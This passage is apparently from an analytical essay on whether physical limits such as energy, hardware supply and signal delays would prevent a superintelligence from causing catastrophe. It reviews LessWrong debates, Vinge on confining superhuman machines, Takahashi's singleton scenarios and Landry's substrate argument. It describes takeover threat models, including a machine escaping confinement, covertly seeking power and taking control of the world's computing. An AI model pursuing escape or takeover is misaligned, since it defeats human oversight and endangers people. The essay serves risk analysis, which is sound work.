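A machine can win a contest without being perfect. If a trader can predict the weather reliably for nine days and her competitors can do so for only eight, she may make money even though nobody can predict it for a month. A small advantage also adds up. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each independent round has about an 82% chance of winning most of 100 rounds, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000.

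The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this advantage would be small in long-term planning. They say detailed predictions matter less over long periods, so people using narrow AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and that chaos reduces the value of extra intelligence without bringing it close to zero. This seems right, but it leaves open how large an advantage a machine would need to take control.

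Superior intelligence gives no advantage in a contest of pure chance, and a weaker side can sometimes arrange one. If a person plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a fair die that the opponent can't observe or influence, even a superintelligence can expect only to break even. Encryption also favours the defender, because a long key is easy to make but practically impossible to guess. A superintelligence would have to look for another weakness, such as a mistake in the software or a person who knows the key.

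## When a bounded superintelligence would still be catastrophic

A machine can obey every physical limit and still be dangerous. When uranium splits in a bomb, only about a thousandth of its mass becomes energy. An antimatter bomb would be far more efficient, but a uranium bomb can still destroy a city. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* used this comparison to argue that an AI doesn't have to be near the limits of efficiency to threaten people.

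A catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The argument that a bounded superintelligence would cause one has five premises:

| Premise | How much physics bears on it |
|---|---|
| The ceiling on machine ability lies above human ability | A great deal, since the limits on energy, speed and memory are all far above what the brain uses |
| The ability needed for a catastrophe lies below the ceiling | Only a little, since it depends mostly on how vulnerable people are |
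| A machine reaches that ability before defences adapt | Partly, since chips, power stations and experiments take time |
| The machine's aims conflict with human survival or control | Not at all |
| Nothing of similar power stops it | Partly, since signal delays and the difficulty of prediction make it harder for one system to dominate |

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. But a false premise wouldn't make people safe, because the argument describes only one route to catastrophe. Machines could also cause one by slowly displacing people from the economy, which wouldn't require them to outrun any defence.

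Nobody knows how much ability a catastrophe requires, but it may not be much more than humans have. People have already built thousands of nuclear weapons. Cannell accepts that an AI could kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, though he thinks this would be very difficult and expects it to get harder as AI tools improve. Another commenter worried that a malevolent AI that could copy itself might need to be only somewhat smarter than an ordinary person to cause a catastrophe. Much of the protection against terrorism comes from the threat of punishment, but a program with thousands of copies would lose little if someone caught one.

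### Fifty million minds on one gigawatt

Suppose no computer can ever match a human brain on less than the 20 watts a brain uses. A large power station produces about one gigawatt, or a billion watts, which is enough to run 50 million machines at that limit, roughly the population of South Korea. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 210 million people on a 40-hour week.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts there as habryka, made this kind of argument in reply to Cannell in 2023. He wrote that even if Cannell was right about the brain, "a superintelligence will just make a brain the size of a factory" and could easily outcompete or destroy humanity. He didn't see why efficiency mattered so much, since people use most of their energy for things other than thinking.

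Cannell called the claim ridiculous and asked for calculations, but his own figure was even higher. At 10 watts per brain, he wrote, a gigawatt could eventually support 100 million brain-equivalents. He agreed that energy isn't an especially tight limit for the first human-level AI, but thought it would be one for a superintelligence, because a system that could clearly overpower humanity must, almost by definition, have more intelligence than humanity, and so needs the computing power and energy to match.

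Even the ability to outthink all of humanity combined is within physical reach. At 20 watts each, eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts, about 5% of the world's present electricity. That standard also seems stricter than catastrophe requires. A small group can seize power without outthinking everyone else combined, because most people aren't working together to stop it.

The main objection to the example is that someone must first build the hardware. Nobody can yet make a computer that matches a brain on 20 watts. With the chips of 2026, a gigawatt can power about 330,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, including cooling, which could perform up to 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The number of brains this equals depends on how much computing a brain does:

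| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Brain-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10<sup>13</sup> | 170 million |
| Cannell | 10<sup>14</sup> | 17 million |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 80,000 |
| Riedel's upper limit | 10<sup>22</sup> | Less than one |

Real GPUs would do worse, because they can perform operations much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. If each of Cannell's 10<sup>14</sup> operations needed its own byte from memory, the same site could run only about 27,000 brains. Copies of one mind would need fewer memory reads per copy, because a chip can read a shared number once and use it for many copies.

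In 2023 Cannell also doubted that anyone could get enough GPUs. He estimated that a gigawatt could power about a million of them, which would cost more than $100 billion, while Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year. He runs a marketplace for renting GPUs, and thought it largely unrealistic that an AI could get even ten times as many as it had by renting or hacking. Supply has grown a lot since then. Some sites now have more than 100,000 GPUs, and a site with 400,000 would need about 1.2 gigawatts, at about 3 kilowatts per GPU including cooling. If people had already built such a site, an AI might not have to build one itself.

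Training is a separate problem. One commenter assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and asked how much a model 10,000 times larger would need. The Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, describe how to divide computation between model size and training data. Under these laws, the larger model also needs 10,000 times as much data, which brings the total to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. The gigawatt site would need 19 million years at full speed to train it.

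This is a serious difficulty for a single factory-sized brain trained with present methods, but not for 50 million copies of a smaller one. The site could train one human-level model in about 70 days at full speed, and copying it would take no further training. The commenter expected that AI systems only somewhat smarter than people would make human labour obsolete long before anyone trained a factory-sized brain.

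### Why many minds are not one better mind

Fifty million ordinary minds may fail at something that one exceptional mind can do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Strong young players advised the team, and it made him work hard, but he won.

Extra minds also help less when parts of a job must happen in order. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and N minds share the rest equally, they finish faster than one mind by a factor of

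1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Amdahl's law says that the sequential part of a task limits how much parallel work can speed it up. If one mind would need 100 years for a project and 1% of the work is sequential, no number of such minds can finish it in less than a year.

Coordination takes time too. Fifty million minds form more than 10<sup>15</sup> pairs, so they can't all talk to one another. If each manager supervised ten others, the organisation would need about eight levels, and a message between two distant members might pass through 15 others. Copies of one mind would have the same background knowledge, so they would have less to explain to one another, but they would tend to make the same mistakes.

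A machine could avoid some of these problems by running fewer minds faster. If energy per operation stayed the same, the gigawatt could power 50,000 minds at 1,000 times human speed instead of 50 million at normal speed. Each would do a year of sequential thinking in less than nine hours, but an experiment that takes a year would still hold up a project.

The example shows that people would not be safe merely because machines could be no more efficient than the brain. Whether the site could overpower anyone would depend on how capable the individual minds were, how well they worked together and what they could do outside the data centre.

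### Whether the energy limit is a firebreak

The need for energy could still slow a takeover enough for people to respond. In the LessWrong post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, Noosphere89 (2022) argued that ideas of a sudden intelligence explosion had mostly proved wrong and that AI would take over gradually. In the comments, Noosphere89 called the Landauer limit a "firebreak" and argued that an AI slightly more intelligent than people could not become orders of magnitude more intelligent within weeks, because it would first have to obtain more energy and computing power. A takeover would therefore take years.

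Noosphere89 assumed that AI would keep running on conventional computers and that its ability would depend on training computation as the Chinchilla laws describe. Other commenters replied that those laws describe one method of training. An AI might design a method that gets more ability from the same computation.

The harshest critic, apparently the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, called the argument "a skyscraper of assumptions". He scaled Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop up to the mass of the Earth, which gives 3 × 10<sup>75</sup> operations per second, 57 orders of magnitude more than the best supercomputer at the time. He first wrote the answer as 3 × 10<sup>65</sup>, then admitted the error was deliberate and asked whether anyone had noticed. He argued that nobody could name anything an AI could do at the higher speed but not at the lower one, and that people would still face an intelligence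 explosion if physics stretched it from a day to a week.

Noosphere89 replied that the calculation used the limit for quantum computers, and that the Landauer limit for conventional computers is about 35 orders of magnitude tighter. Noosphere89 also argued that reversible and quantum computers are unlikely to be practical before 2100.

That is a fair reply to the calculation, but it doesn't show that physical limits would act as a firebreak. Today's chips still use several orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit requires, so the main constraint on an AI would be the time needed to build chips and power stations. With present chips, a thousandfold expansion of the gigawatt site would use more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Even if the whole industry doubled every year, the expansion would take ten years.

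Better software could provide a similar gain without any new power stations. Davidson and colleagues estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, and an AI that achieved only three of them could do as much as one with a thousand times the hardware. Their estimate is speculative, and the AI might need a lot of computing time for experiments, but the energy supply wouldn't stop it.

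The post also claimed that the Landauer limit would keep superintelligence out of private hands, so no one could run one in a basement. But Noosphere89 later accepted that people would probably pay for 300 to 5,000 watts to get 10 or 100 times the brain's computing power, and that this could lead to a singularity like Vinge's. A few electric heaters use about 5,000 watts, so a machine that needed that much power could run in a basement.

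The two sides disagreed more about speed than about danger. Noosphere89 thought a superhuman AI could take over within several years, perhaps too fast for the public to notice, and put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 30–60%. A delay of several years helps only if people notice the danger and use the time to respond.

### Vinge on confinement and extinction

People could try to confine a superintelligence. Vinge (1993) reports in *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his NASA paper, that Drexler argued people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely.

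Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to the outside, by captors who thought a million times more slowly. He was sure that over a period of years they would find a way to escape. A decade of planning by the prisoner would take just over five minutes of the captors' time.

There is enough energy to run such a prisoner. At the brain's efficiency, a brain-equivalent running a million times faster would need 20 million watts, so a gigawatt site could run 50 of them. In Vinge's example, the prisoner has plenty of time to think but receives very little information. If the captors answered one message a minute, the prisoner would experience a wait of almost two years for each reply. It could think much longer about each message than a human prisoner could, but both would get at most 1,440 replies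 a day, so it would have no more chances to learn from its mistakes. Tight limits on communication might therefore work better than Vinge expected, though they would also make the machine much less useful.

Vinge was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Because of the same competition, he didn't expect governments to prevent the singularity, even if they all feared it. His claim concerns engineering and human rivalry, since no law of physics makes a safe machine weaker than an unsafe one. It would fail if safe designs proved equally capable or if governments could enforce an agreement.

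Vinge considered human extinction possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He thought superhuman beings would still have uses for minds of about human ability. Some of these minds might only process signals, while others might be very humanlike but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. These might be the closest thing left to human beings. He hoped instead that people would become their own successors and that those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly.

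### One ruler, several rivals or many dependents

A powerful machine might also face others like it. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, asks which physical and technical constraints would let one system dominate. He works at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and describes four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Upper bound | Machines never learn to act without human instructions |
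| Ecosystem | Machines act on their own, but none can become strong enough to dominate, and they come to depend on one another |
| Multipolar | One machine could dominate, but treaties or rivalry prevent it |
| Singleton | One machine gains a decisive advantage |

By a decisive advantage, Takahashi means an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent.

The upper-bound scenario depends on whether people can build a machine that copes with unfamiliar situations. Takahashi finds no physical law against it, but thinks the cost is uncertain. Engineers who couldn't design such a machine directly might build a simpler one that could improve itself. Self-improvement would be much easier if the machine's design could be divided into modules. Ten modules with 1,000 possible versions each can combine in 10<sup>30</sup> ways, but a machine that could improve each module separately would need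 only 10,000 tests. He notes that nobody has shown that a human-level mind can be divided into modules that can be improved separately.

Energy efficiency affects how far machines can surpass people. Takahashi estimates that the brain uses about 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per calculation and that the Landauer limit for a 10-bit calculation is about 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. His own formula gives a value nearer 10<sup>−19</sup>, which would leave more room for improvement. Either way, he concludes that physics permits an ordinary device to match the brain, but that conventional computers would need a lot of energy to go far beyond it. This would favour an ecosystem of limited machines.

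A machine could escape that outcome by renewing its own hardware, which Takahashi calls an inward intelligence explosion. To use new physical effects, it would have to run experiments, which take as long as the processes they study. Simulation can be faster for predicting how known parts behave together. But simulating the basic physics of the parts usually takes longer than the real event, because it has to follow much finer detail.

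An outward explosion, in which one machine takes control of most of the world's computing power, would have to contend with signal delays between distant sites. The machine could place copies of itself around the world to react locally, but keeping them in agreement would be hard. According to the CAP theorem in computer science, if a broken cable cuts off a copy in Tokyo from one in London, each copy must either wait for the repair or act on information that may no longer match the other's. Another theorem shows that when messages can take arbitrarily long, the copies cannot be guaranteed to agree if even one of them fails. Real systems usually cope by waiting, which would give the machine's rivals time to act.

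Takahashi also argues that a small lead wouldn't be enough to dominate. Because many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow, a machine with 1,000 times its rival's computing power might handle only about ten more variables. It would need an overwhelming lead to be sure the rival couldn't surprise it.

A temporary lead could still become permanent. Suppose rivals need two years to copy a new method. By then, a machine that used the method to double its resources every year would have four times as much, and one that doubled them every month would have almost 17 million times as much. This is why Takahashi considers hardware renewal so important to the singleton scenario.

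He thinks that whether one machine rules or several compete might depend less on physics than on whether designers can limit the machines' tendency to acquire resources. Treaties could also restrain the machines, though not reliably.

Takahashi's caution about a singleton comes partly from his assumptions. He assumes that new technology spreads to everyone after a certain time and that imbalances of power usually even out. He also sets a very high standard for a decisive advantage, which requires an answer to every possible move. People who overthrow governments rarely meet that standard, and a machine might not need to either.

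A world without a single ruler could also be catastrophic. Takahashi points out that nobody could shut down an ecosystem of machines, because people would depend on it too heavily, as they do on the internet and the power grid today. They might also be unable to predict how the ecosystem would behave as a whole. They could permanently lose control even if no machine tried to take it.

### Slow economic displacement

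Cannell expects a gradual loss of this kind. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he tells readers that they will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive, not in a sudden attack by nanomachines. An AI doesn't age, so it can take its time, and he thinks that if it does cause human extinction, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy.

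The human brain's efficiency offers workers little protection against being undercut by machines. A machine that thought on 20 watts would use about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $18 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A person needs roughly 100 watts of food energy, plus housing and medicine. The machine's hardware would cost more than its electricity, but if the total fell below what a person needs to live on, employers could use the machine instead of paying a living wage.

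Cannell thinks people would remain useful as efficient general-purpose robots long after AI had taken most of the better-paid intellectual jobs. He therefore doubts that even a hostile AI would gain by killing everyone, and expects it to seek power covertly instead. One commenter wasn't reassured, because he didn't want to spend the end of his life as an AI's robot. People would also remain useful only until machines could do physical work more cheaply. After that, their survival would depend on whether they still owned property, received public support or had enough political power to demand it.

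Cannell also disputes that AI systems would have alien aims by default. Companies train language models on human writing, which he compares to copying a person's mind from examples of its inputs and outputs. He predicted that such systems would share many human habits and weaknesses, and he thinks they do. A critic replied that an AI can be able to imitate human values without acting on them. Cannell accepts that humanlike minds could be dangerous, because people are dangerous.

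### Landry's argument about materials

Forrest Landry, a researcher and philosopher, thinks the conflict comes from what machines are made of. His argument, called substrate-needs convergence, starts from the fact that machines and living things need different conditions. For example, making computer chips takes very high temperatures, and chips run best when cold, while people can live only within a narrow temperature range.

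The argument applies to machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. It has four steps:

1. Everything such machines do changes their surroundings, and no control system can detect and correct all of these changes.
2. Some of the changes help the machines that cause them to last longer or produce more parts.
3. Those machines become more common, as in natural selection, even if no machine aims at this.
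4. The surroundings gradually come to suit machines and not people.

*Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that such machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that the only safe option is not to build them. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, also predicts the end of all carbon-based life.

Critics have attacked the comparison with natural selection because selection requires copies that vary, and machines can check their copies for errors. If three copies of a stored bit each have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong about three times in a trillion. With seven copies, the chance falls to about 3.5 in 10<sup>23</sup>. One machine that controlled everything might therefore prevent almost all variation for a very long time. Selection would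 be much harder to avoid among several competing machines with different designs.

Supporters answer that copying information correctly doesn't control what a machine does to its surroundings. They add that restraint would have to be almost universal, because any group of machines that abandoned it could keep growing at the expense of the rest. This is a real danger, but its likelihood depends on whether the other machines could find and stop such a group. Critics also point out that the argument gives no timescale, and a process that took a billion years would matter far less than one that took a century.

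Machines and people can coexist even if they need different conditions. Silicon melts at more than 1,400 °C, but chip factories keep that heat inside furnaces while people work nearby. The danger comes from growth, because enough machines could overheat the planet with their waste heat or cover the land people use for food. A biological civilisation whose energy use grew without limit would do the same.

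Landry also claims, in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, that two agents will become more aligned over time to the degree that they share a metabolism, and will drift apart to the degree that they don't. There are many counterexamples. People have nearly the same metabolism and still fight wars, often over things both sides need. They have also driven many other mammals to extinction. Shared needs make creatures compete for the same food and land, when they might otherwise have left each other alone.

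The argument is a reasonable warning about self-sufficient machines that compete without restraint, but it is far from a proof that safety is impossible. Some readers have dismissed it as crankery, partly because Landry's own writing is hard to follow.

### How the danger depends on the substrate

The material a mind runs on affects which physical limit it reaches first. Enhanced human brains would reach their limits soonest. One of Cannell's commenters calculated that blood flow could carry away 160 watts if the brain were about 3 °C warmer than the blood reaching it, so heat would permit about eight times the brain's present power. Skull size and slow nerve signals are tighter limits. Genetic changes made before birth would also take about 20 years to produce an adult. Vinge expected such enhancement to create "a rather sinister elite". A machine built from scratch might be kinder, since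 people, as he noted, evolved to see competition as deadly.

Conventional chips could run minds much faster than human brains do, but whoever runs them needs enough chips and electricity. That gives an advantage to the companies and governments with the largest data centres, or to an AI that gained control of them.

Reversible machines could do more with the same power, but they would need far more hardware. If energy per operation fell in proportion to speed, a site running its circuits at 1% of full speed could power 10,000 times as many of them and do 100 times as much work. The gigawatt site could then do the work of five billion brains instead of 50 million, though each mind would think 100 times more slowly. Craig Gidney, who writes about quantum computing, warns on his blog that a machine that avoids the Landauer limit can still need energy for other things, such as correcting errors.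 Cold machines on Earth also need energy for refrigeration.

A system spread across the world would be hard to switch off, but slow to act as a single unit. Takahashi thinks this slowness would limit a computer network that "woke up", as Vinge imagined, and that the result would probably be an ecosystem or machines that never surpass people.

| Substrate | Limit it meets first | Speed | Concentration of power | Danger to people |
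|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced brains | Skull size, slow nerves and the time a person takes to grow up | Close to human, with improvements over decades | A small elite could gain an advantage | Some people could dominate the rest, but slowly enough for others to respond |
| Conventional chips | Supply of chips and electricity | Potentially far above human, with hardware growing over months or years | Favours whoever controls the largest data centres | A takeover or economic displacement is possible even at the brain's efficiency |
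| Reversible or cold machines | Amount of hardware, error correction and, on Earth, refrigeration | Slower for each reversible mind, but with much more work in total | Favours whoever controls the most factories and materials | Small until someone can build them on a large scale, then possibly greater than with conventional chips |
| Widely distributed systems | Signal delay and disagreement between copies | Fast locally but slow as a whole | Tends to divide among several systems | People could lose control of something they can't switch off, even if no single machine rules |
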